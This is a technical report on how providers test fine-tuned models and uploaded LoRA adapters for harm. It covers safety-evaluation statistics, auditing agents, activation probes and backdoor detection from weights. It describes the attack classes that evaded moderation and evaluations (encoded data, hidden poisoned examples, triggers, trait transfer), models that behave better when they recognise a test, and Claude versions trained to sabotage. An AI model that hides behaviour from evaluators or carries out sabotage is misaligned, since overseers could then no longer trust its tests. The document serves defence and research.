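OpenAI and Microsoft both describe fixed limits. If the limit is a 10% failure rate, a model that fails on 1% of prompts before fine-tuning could fail on 9% afterward and still pass. If the base model fails on 9.5%, a trivial change could get the customer blocked. Testing the base model on the same prompts shows how much fine-tuning raised the failure rate.

A provider deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should compare it with the untouched base model, because users will experience the whole change. In Kaplan's tests, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on entirely correct medical advice, though that figure rests on only 35 questions. Kaplan used this correct-advice model as the baseline for measuring the effect of harmful advice, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning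 itself but leaves out the 19-point drop.

Suppose both models answer the same 400 harmful requests. The base model fails on 20 and the fine-tuned model on 36, including 12 on which both fail. So b = 24 prompts became worse and c = 8 became better. The increase is (b − c)/n = 16/400, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √31.36 / 400 = 1.4 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. If the provider had used different prompts for each model, the interval would have been wider, about 0.5 to 7.5.

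Small increases take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ (at the usual 5% significance level), a provider needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers from each model. For a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, that is about 4,000. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

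It makes sense to set both a fixed limit for all models and a limit on the increase over the base model.

### System prompts, temperature and reasoning

Customers often put the same system prompt, or standing instruction, before every training example, and the model may then show its new behaviour mainly when that prompt is present. A test without it could miss the behaviour. But the customer can send a different system prompt after release, so the provider should test both with the customer's training prompt and with no system prompt. Neither company's public description covers which system prompts it uses in testing.

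Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word-piece. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting points for the randomness) at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These results probably overstate the problem for OpenAI and Microsoft, because requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and neither company lists copyright among its categories here. All 15 self-harm prompts were stable.

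Larsen recommends asking each prompt several times at higher temperatures. That is good advice for classifying individual prompts, but a provider usually wants the overall failure rate. If it collects N answers by asking each prompt k times, the variance of the estimated rate is

(kσ_b² + σ_w²) / N,

where σ_b² measures how much the failure rate differs between prompts and σ_w² how much answers to the same prompt vary. The variance is smallest at k = 1, so the provider should spend its budget on new prompts if it has them. Repeats are useful for estimating what persistent users can get. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of success.

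Reasoning can make a bigger difference than either of these settings. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers can often shorten it or switch it off to save money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, 75% of them paired with subtly harmful answers, and then tested it on 240 new ones. Kaplan's judge labelled 2% of the model's answers harmful with reasoning on, and 42% of the same model's answers harmful with reasoning off. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task required, it scored within about 3 percentage points of the correct-advice model with reasoning on, but 30 points worse with reasoning off.

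Most of the change did not show on those questions when the model reasoned first, even for only 256 tokens. This is possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers directly. The experiment used one reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, and the gap may differ in other models. Still, testing with reasoning off takes little extra work. A provider that tests only with reasoning on should not let customers turn it off.

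### Earlier checkpoints

OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the last three as models that customers can use. It offers them because a model may do well early on and later start memorising its examples. OpenAI says that in reinforcement fine-tuning, customers can also stop the job at a chosen checkpoint and get a model from the middle of the run.

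The public documents don't establish whether OpenAI tests every checkpoint from a fine-tuning job or only the last. OpenAI says that it assesses "the resulting model" when a job is complete. Logs that customers have posted show two earlier checkpoints, then the finished model, then a single line announcing an evaluation. Error messages in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, refer to a particular "snapshot", which fits either possibility.

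Fraser and colleagues found that, for models trained on ordinary data, harmfulness either rose with further epochs or stayed at its raised level. In those cases, the final model would be the most important one to test. This may not hold for other data, particularly a file whose order or content changes the model's behavior in different ways at different points in training. The simplest rule is to let customers use only checkpoints that have passed. Testing three checkpoints costs three times as much as testing one, so a provider could wait to test an earlier checkpoint until a customer asks for it.

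### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model answers n independent prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all 330 test answers are clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.9%. The true rate could be zero, but a rate above 0.9% would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. One failure in 330 raises the bound to about 1.4%, and two raise it to 1.9%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers with no failures. Even then, 10,000 harmful requests could produce up to ten harmful answers on average.

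Dividing the prompts among categories weakens the result for each. If a provider spreads 330 prompts evenly over 13 categories, each gets about 25, and if the model passes every prompt in a category, the provider can conclude only that its failure rate there is below about 11%. Having many categories also makes the provider more likely to block a harmless model. If such a model has a 1% chance of failing each category by chance, independently, it has a 12% chance of failing at least one.

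The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer. If the judge catches only 77%, as Kaplan's did on harmful medical advice, the bound rises from 0.9% to about 1.2%. Using reworded questions also raises the bound, because answers to different versions of a question tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of comparisons by up to three. In the worst case, 330 prompts made by rewording 55 questions would count as about 110 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.7%.

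These figures apply only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a customer has planted a backdoor that activates when the input contains a certain phrase, and on average one test prompt in 10,000 contains it. A test of 330 prompts then has about a 3% chance of including the phrase. If the test generator never produces the phrase, the chance is zero no matter how many prompts are run.

### Models that recognise a test

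A test can act as a trigger, because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better during it than with real users. As Kaplan recounts, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this, and other researchers have found that larger models are better at recognising tests. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Kaplan looked for the effect in the fine-tuned models. Two judges rated the test questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. On 11% to 15% of questions, Qwen mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, both before fine-tuning and after training on medical advice. The share was 34% after training on risky financial advice. However, behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from 30 questions,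 and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

A provider can make its test harder for the model to recognise by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones in the customer's format, using the customer's system prompt. It can also compare the model's failure rates on these disguised requests and on obvious test questions. If the model refuses the obvious ones but complies with the disguised ones, the provider should investigate before releasing it.

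The test tasks should also resemble the customer's intended use. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A chat test is therefore not enough for a fine-tuned model that customers will give tools.

### When the test goes wrong

As with the data check, the public evidence on the reliability of OpenAI's test comes mainly from customers' unconfirmed forum posts. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, from October 2025, a customer reported repeating a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuning job with the same data, seed and settings. The first model had passed the safety test, but the second failed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and step-by-step plans for doing it. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again,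 but did not explain what had gone wrong.

Chance can produce the same pattern when a model is close to the limit. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, training Llama-3.2-1B on the same data with different seeds gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. With a limit of 0.75, some of those models would have passed and others would have failed. The October customer kept the seed fixed, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

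Other customers have reported that the test did not run properly. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several reported errors in the "refusals_v3" evaluation, in categories such as hate and illicit acts. After the reply about an update, another customer said the errors were continuing. In February 2026, customers in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* described internal errors with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and some had tried several completely different data sets. In May, a customer in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reported the same failure on two GPT-4.1 nano jobs and one GPT-4o mini job.

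A provider can separate faults in its test from faults in a customer's model by also testing control models. Every day it could test the base model, one fine-tuned model known to be safe and one known to be harmful. If the safe model fails or the harmful one passes, the provider should stop issuing verdicts until it finds the cause. It should allow for small variations in the control results, since Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

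Whether to release models while the test is down is a harder decision, but holding them back is safer. Suppose, as before, that a provider receives 10,000 modifications a year and 20 are harmful. If dishonest customers submitted at random times, holding models back during a one-day outage would delay 27 customers and stop an average of 0.05 harmful modifications. But dishonest customers could wait for an outage, and customers discuss outages in public.

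A provider can hold a model back without marking it as failed. In the February case, OpenAI marked the job as failed after a third attempt that began 41 minutes after the first. Customers wasted time changing data that may have had nothing wrong with it. A better system would mark the job "not tested", keep the weights, and repeat the test automatically once the service recovered, without charging for another training run. It would also keep the model unavailable in the meantime. In the May case, the customer's log showed a new fine-tuned model before the evaluation began, and the customer asked whether it was usable. OpenAI's guide covers models that fail the test but not those whose test never finishes.

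Sometimes the model itself stops producing usable answers. Kaplan let Qwen write up to 8,000 tokens per reply. After Qwen was trained on correct medical advice, at least one of its replies reached that limit without giving an answer on 30% of questions. This almost never happened with the original model. If 30 of 330 answers are missing and the other 300 are harmless, the failure rate among answered prompts is zero. If all 30 missing answers would have been harmful, the rate across all 330 prompts is 9%. The provider should report missing answers separately and retry those prompts with a higher limit. If many are still missing, it should treat the test as incomplete.

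## Auditing the data and the model together

A harmful fine-tuning job can get past both a content filter and a safety evaluation. The filter scores examples one at a time, an approach that Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue is inherently limited in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*. The evaluation asks every model the same questions, so it can miss a model that misbehaves only under conditions it learned from the customer's file, such as a particular system prompt. But the provider can read that file before choosing the questions.

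Reading the file first can make a large difference. In one audit by Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% of a standard set of harmful requests. With the system prompt from the training file in front of the same requests, the rate was 84%. The base model's rate was 0% both times. If r is the rate of harmful answers and c is the condition found in the file, the extra harm that training tied to that condition is

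[r_tuned(c) − r_base(c)] − [r_tuned − r_base] = (84 − 0) − (10 − 0) = 74 points.

The formula subtracts the base model's rates because some prompts make any model more likely to give harmful answers. In another audit, the base model gave harmful answers 5% of the time when given the prompt from the file, and the fine-tuned model did so 51% of the time.

### An agent that reads the file first

Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step. The agent could read individual lines of the training file or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model. It could also question the base and fine-tuned models side by side, write and run Python code, and run HEx-PHI, a public benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as published or adapted to what it had found in the file. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.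 A 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 GPT models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from attacks in the research literature, all of which had got past OpenAI's existing defences. The researchers confirmed that each of these models gave harmful answers under the right conditions before including it. The other five came from harmless data: general instructions, helpful conversations, protein sequences, texts in Kashmiri, and deliberately insecure code for teaching. The agent (Claude Sonnet 4) audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set.

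The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates, along with the AUC.

| Tools the agent had | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
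| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless because the agent had no basis for choosing questions. Reading the data was much more informative, but the agent opened one line at a time and a typical audit lasted only about 24 steps. If 1% of a file is harmful, 24 random lines have a 21% chance of including at least one harmful example (1 − 0.99²⁴). The file summary addresses this by having a smaller model go through the examples 100 at a time and copy out anything suspicious. The agent then uses those lines to build its tests. Adding the summary to data access and model questioning raised the detection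 rate from 20.3% to 43.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

### How far to trust the figures

The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, but that rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. The audits were 20 repeats on each of five models, so they weren't independent. Even if they had been, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With only five models, even if none had ever set off a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmless jobs that would do so is 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Five jobs also can't represent the range of files that real customers send.

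Small changes to the threshold also change the detection rate a lot, because the agent gives whole-number scores. When the agent had all its tools, the threshold for 1% false positives was 9. Raising it to 10 removes the one false alarm but lowers detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

This probably explains the strangest row in the table, where the same tools without Python caught 4.2%. Python is very unlikely to account for the 52-point difference, because the two sets of tools were within a point of each other at 5% false positives. Giving top scores to a couple of harmless jobs would be enough to cause the drop.

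The 56.2% is also the best of nine results on the same 13 models, so it is probably somewhat too high. A provider should choose its tools and threshold on one group of jobs and measure the error rates on another. On this evidence, the combination of data, questions and the adapted benchmark looks like the safer choice, because it had the highest AUC and still caught 45.3% with no false positives. Extra tools helped the agent find weaknesses in harmless models as well as harmful ones.

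Combining several audits made the results steadier. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and run its own tests before setting the final score. Limited to reading the data and asking questions, this agent caught 49.4% of harmful jobs at zero false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. One unusual score matters less when another agent can check the reasons behind it. The test used the same five harmless jobs, so the zero false-positive figure is no more reliable than the 1% above.

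### Documented bypasses

The test set also shows what has got past the usual checks. OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the eight files. It flagged examples in two files because the researchers had built them from HelpSteer, an ordinary public data set in which the model flags 10.75% of examples. One of the two also had a small number of harmful examples mixed in, and the moderation model flagged none of those.

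The table groups seven of the eight jobs into classes. Its percentages are rates of harmful answers in individual audits that Egler and colleagues published as samples.

| Class | What it passed | Standard test, then test fitted to the data | How the auditor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded content (two jobs) | Content filter; standard test, at least in part | 14% then 35% for one; 49% on the fitted test for the other | Caught both at least some of the time; one encoding was much harder |
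| A few bad examples in a large file | Content filter and standard test | 2% then 51% | Often missed it from single lines; caught it with the file summary |
| Harmless-looking examples tied to a prompt (two jobs) | Content filter; standard test for at least one | 10% then 84%; 0.7% then 31% | Caught both and explained the pattern |
| Triggered behaviour | Content filter and standard test | 6% then 40% | Gave it some of the highest scores |
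| Traits carried by unrelated data | Content filter and standard test | 4%, against 5% for the base model; no fitted test | Lowest detection rate |

The model trained on harmless general instructions failed 7% of the standard test in its sample audit. Several of the harmful models failed less of it, so no pass mark on that test could have let the harmless model through while stopping them.

The agent's success on triggered behaviour may not carry over to new attacks. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4's training data described this kind of backdoor. The trigger was also plainly visible in the test file. A trigger made from an ordinary topic or phrase would be harder to notice, and the researchers expect the agent to miss some such triggers.

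An auditor learns almost nothing from reading the training file when an attack uses unrelated data to pass on a trait. The examples came from a model that was already misaligned, but nothing in them hinted at what they would teach. When the auditor did raise an alarm, it often did so because it suspected a different attack. This class of attack is less worrying for providers than it sounds, because the method may require a misaligned model with the same architecture as the provider's.

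The eighth job used insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects too. In the sample audit, the agent described the faults in the code correctly and in detail, then gave the job an 8. At a threshold of 9, the provider would have released it.

### False alarms and other mistakes

Some of the supposed false positives were arguably right. The agent gave the Kashmiri model a 4, reporting that it still refused dangerous requests in English but tried to answer them in Kashmiri, though mostly in gibberish. It gave the protein model a 6 after the model answered questions about weaponising proteins that the base model had refused. It also gave a 6 to the model trained on insecure code for teaching, which wrote insecure code when nobody had asked for it.

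Egler and colleagues count these jobs as benign because nobody designed them to cause harm. A provider has to care about the result as well as the intention, so it would do better to ask the auditor for two scores, one for how much less safe the model has become and one for how much the data looks designed to cause harm. The provider would use the first to decide whether to release the model, and the second to decide whether to suggest a repair to the customer or investigate them.

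A skilled auditor can also get a harmful answer out of almost any model if it tries hard enough, and the auditor did this with the model trained on general instructions. The audit should again count only the difference from the base model.

The written reports need checking too. The report on the HelpSteer model refers to four concerning answers out of 172 test cases, although the benchmark has 330 requests. A reviewer who has to defend a rejection should work from the raw answers.

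The verdicts also vary from one audit to the next. If the agent catches an attack 56% of the time and the customer can submit it three times, at least one attempt gets through 82% of the time. A provider should therefore apply its first verdict again when a customer resubmits the same file or a close copy.

An attacker could also target the auditor, which reads text the attacker may have written. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, either with data the auditor can't interpret or with data that manipulates it. The auditor's own safeguards can also interfere with an audit. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 refused to engage with encoded material or with questions about chemical and biological weapons. Performance also varied by model. With data and questions, OpenAI's o3 had a detection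 rate of 16.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### What an audit costs

One audit with data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1. The researchers' average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1%. The benchmark and the file summary cost extra. An aggregated audit combines at least eleven audits, so it costs roughly $11, or 9% of the price of an average job. A provider with 10,000 jobs a year would pay about $10,000 for single audits or $110,000 for aggregated ones.

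That percentage is misleading for small jobs. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier cost less than $0.20 to train, so even the cheapest audit would cost more than five times as much. A provider that sets its audit budget as a share of the training fee would spend least on some of the most dangerous files. A flat minimum charge per job would avoid this.

### Reading activations with probes

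Encoded jobs have a weakness that doesn't depend on anyone working out the code. To answer an encoded request, the fine-tuned model has to recover its meaning, and the activations then reflect that meaning even though the text does not. A probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. In its usual form it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations at one layer for the last word-piece of the request, and w and b come from training on labelled requests. If p exceeds a threshold, the provider's software flags the request. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

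Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test probes. It includes seven successful attacks with different encodings, and harmless fine-tuning jobs. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on each job. They then trained a single probe on activations from many of these copies, using four of the encodings, and kept the other three for testing.

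In the test, the probe caught every request in the four familiar encodings, and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of requests in the other three. The headline figure of over 99% is correct as an average, but not for every encoding. OpenAI's moderation model caught at most 0.2%. A separate Claude model told to watch for encoded messages caught between 45.8% and 100%, depending on the encoding. Asking the fine-tuned model to judge its own input worked better, catching 87.4% to 99.9%, but a provider would be relying on a model the attacker had trained.

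These percentages can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%, which comes from judging whole fine-tuning jobs before release, across eight kinds of attack. The probe checks one request at a time while customers use the model, and it was tested on only one kind of attack. A provider could apply the probe before release by running the customer's training file through the fine-tuned model and counting the flagged examples, but Youstra and colleagues didn't test this.

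All the encoded requests in CIFR are harmful, because the researchers left harmless use of those models undefined. A probe that had only learned to recognise encoded text would therefore score just as well on them. The probe's accuracy of at least 99.9% on the protein data is somewhat reassuring, since that data also looks unlike ordinary English. But a provider should test the probe on harmless encoded requests before using it to block anyone.

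Youstra and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They did not test attackers who know about the probe and train against it, and they did not train the probe on attacks that hide information in the choice between two harmless phrasings. They also dropped two stronger encodings because the model couldn't learn them, though future models may be able to.

One of their experiments bears on how hard a probe would be to evade. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 or so directions all predicted harm almost perfectly. An attacker would therefore have trouble erasing every sign of harm, but any single probe uses only one direction and could miss harm that shows up in the others. Using several probes with different directions seems a sensible precaution.

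A later study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), supports the basic idea. The researchers tested probes on five encodings. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the encodings, the AUC rose to 0.9885, even though they did not retrain the probe. Youstra and colleagues had found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on encodings, and that adding one family of encodings to its training data greatly improved it. A provider should probably include some encoded data when it trains a probe.

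A provider can also use activations to judge a whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the differences between the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's can reveal the subject of the training. A provider with the training file could check whether that subject matches the file. *CANARY* (2026) proposes detecting contaminated training from activations without labelled examples, on the grounds that signs of contamination appear there before the model's answers become harmful.

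### Newer auditors, and whether providers use them

The most direct successor to the auditing agent gets the fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They trained one LoRA adapter that makes each copy state its behaviour when asked. If W is the base model's weights, Δ is the customer's change to them and I is the adapter, the provider runs W + Δ + I and asks the model whether it does anything unusual. One adapter serves every job on the same base model, and the method doesn't need the customer's training data.

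Shenoy and colleagues tested the method on nine models that had been through attacks with encoded data, a type of attack absent from the adapter's training. Another model condensed the answers into five guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The method succeeded in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%) but never succeeded on two of the nine models. The test included no harmless jobs, so it gives no false positive rate. A related test suggests that false positives could be a problem, because the method reported deliberate underperformance in about 16% of answers from models that had other faults, compared with 33% of answers from two models trained to underperform deliberately.

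In newer tests, too, more tools don't reliably make a better auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an agent 13 sets of tools. Tools that produced accurate evidence when used on their own often failed to improve the agent's conclusions. The agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Shenoy and colleagues report the best result so far on these models, 59% with their adapter against 53% for the next-best tool. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms either.

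Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft describes an auditing agent among its checks on customers' fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs in January, after which the main study cannot be repeated on the same service.

The nearest published case of a company using such an agent is Anthropic's audit of its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, while the agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

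The agent had found clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging the scores hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, too close to 2 to stand out. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A provider can have a person do the same for customers' jobs, reading the few highest-scoring transcripts from each audit whatever the overall score.

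## Screening uploaded LoRA adapters

A provider that hosts adapters trained elsewhere has no training file for an auditing agent to read. A safety evaluation should still catch an adapter that openly answers harmful requests, but it will probably miss a backdoor, so researchers have looked for signs of backdoors in the adapter's weights. Before examining the weights, the provider has to open the file safely and determine what it contains.

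### Checking the file

Some file formats can run code on the machine that opens them. PyTorch files ending in .bin normally use Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as data. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default, but a provider can't assume every tool it uses does the same. The safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a text header. Cloudflare and Together AI require it for uploaded adapters, while Fireworks AI still accepted both formats in June 2026. A provider that accepts .bin files should convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine and serve only the converted copy.

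The customer writes the configuration file that names the adapter's base model, so the name may be wrong. Cloudflare, for example, asks customers to enter the model type as mistral, gemma or llama. The adapter's matrix dimensions are better evidence, since an adapter made for activations of length 4096 can't fit a model that uses 3584. But dimensions don't distinguish a base model from a fine-tuned version of it. An adapter made for one will load on the other and may behave differently there. The provider should run its tests on the exact weights it will serve, and identify those weights by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), because two different files can share a name.

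An adapter's rank is easy to check because it equals the number of rows in A. Sail Research's *LoRAs* sets a maximum rank of 32 for the one model it lists, and warns that an adapter over the limit will fail "validation or inference". Failing at validation is much better, because the server has already loaded the file by the time it runs inference.

Training software usually multiplies BA by α/r, where α is set in the configuration file. At rank 16, an α of 16 leaves BA unchanged and an α of 64 makes the change four times as strong. The file can also set a different α for individual matrices. In October 2025, Fireworks AI ignored any configuration fields it did not require. If α was one of them, an adapter could have run at a different strength from the one its maker tested. Every check below should therefore use the strength that the provider's server will apply.

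The names of the arrays in the weights file show which matrices the adapter changes, and the provider should compare them with the configuration file and with its own list of permitted matrices. The weights file may also contain complete replacement layers, which PEFT, the most common adapter library, stores under a setting called "modules_to_save". These layers have legitimate uses, such as adding vocabulary, but they aren't products of two thin matrices, so a detector that looks only for pairs of A and B will skip them. The provider can refuse such files or subtract the base model's layer and examine the difference. Variants of LoRA can also store extra numbers. DoRA, for instance, rescales the columns of W + BA, so BA is only part of the change.

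A provider can test these checks with a file that ought to fail them. Layerfault's *lora-anomaly-suite* is a harmless adapter built for this purpose, with an unusual rank, unusual scaling and full layers alongside the low-rank weights. The scanner's maker is sure that two of its rules will flag the file and lists six more as unconfirmed, so the file is useful as a checklist, but a provider can't use it to estimate a detection rate.

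Other descriptions that come with an adapter are weak evidence because an uploader can edit them, and they are often sparse. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image-generator adapters on a large hosting platform. About 21% contained a detailed record of their training, and another 45% gave only the base model, a step count and one trigger word.

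### Turning an adapter into twenty numbers

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of weight-space detection simple enough to follow by hand. It uses only the attention part of the model's 21st layer. Attention lets each word-piece draw on the ones before it, and it has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier word-pieces to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the activations.

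For each of the four, the detector starts from the product

ΔW = BA.

It can't use A and B separately, because many different pairs give the same product. If G is any invertible r by r matrix, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

In a 2 by 2 example, one adapter might have a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 as B and the identity matrix as A. Another might swap the two matrices. Both adapters change the model in exactly the same way, but a statistic computed from B alone can differ between them. For example, the ratio of B's larger diagonal entry to its smaller one is 4 in the first adapter and 1 in the second.

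The next step is to find the singular values of ΔW. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of these pieces, and at rank 16 at most 16 of them are above zero. Computing them from a 4096 by 4096 matrix would be wasteful, so the method first factors the thin matrices:

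B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A,

where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is r by r. Then

ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, with M = R_B R_Aᵀ.

The Q matrices preserve lengths, so M has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, compared with 16,777,216 in ΔW.

The detector then computes five statistics for each matrix:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
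- the overall size, √(Σσ_j²), known as the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, E = σ₁ / Σσ_j
- the entropy, H = −Σ p_j ln p_j, where p_j = σ_j / Σσ_j
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Kurtosis is the only one that needs the full product.

Suppose an adapter has rank 4 and singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 10, so the concentration is 4/10 = 0.40. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39 for four equal values. If a second adapter has singular values 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is again 10, but the concentration is 0.90 and the entropy only 0.43, because one component accounts for nearly all of the total. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second one, because a backdoor often teaches the model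 one simple rule, to give a fixed response when the trigger appears.

Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers. The statistics have very different ranges, so the detector standardises each one by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the activation probes described earlier, then combines the standardised numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the regression to adapters they know to be clean or backdoored.

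The threshold is set using a separate group of labelled adapters. If every backdoored adapter in that group scores above every clean one, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, it would be 0.35. If the scores overlap, the method uses the threshold with the largest difference between detection rate and false positive rate. That rule is a poor fit for a provider because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of missed backdoors, even though clean adapters are far more common.

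### What the perfect result establishes

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the detector and set its threshold, then tested it on 50 more of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

If a detector makes no mistakes on 50 clean adapters, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 6%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for safety evaluations. The bound on the share of missed backdoors is the same. A host that receives 10,000 uploads a year could therefore get up to about 600 false alarms, even if the real adapters resembled those in the test.

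The adapters that customers upload may not resemble the ones used to test the detector, which were very similar to those it was trained on. Both the training and test sets used the same two types of trigger, a rare string and a short phrase, with poisoned examples making up 1% to 5% of the data. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight data sets used for the clean training adapters. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not adapt to the detector, and they did not establish how well it would work against one who did.

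The signs of a backdoor also differed between models. Used alone, concentration was the most informative statistic for Qwen, entropy for Gemma and kurtosis for Llama, where its average AUC was 0.98. The choice of layer made a large difference. On the researchers' combined 0-to-1 measure of how easily clean and backdoored adapters could be told apart, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. A provider would have to find the best statistic and layer again for each base model, and the detector can't assess an adapter that doesn't modify the chosen layer.

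### A larger model and other ranks

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested 19 weight statistics on adapters that all did the same task. Each adapter sorted prompts into ordinary ones and prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions past a system's defences. The detector therefore could not succeed by recognising differences between tasks.

The best statistic measured how unevenly the adapter changed the model. For each changed matrix, Lelle computed

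‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out),

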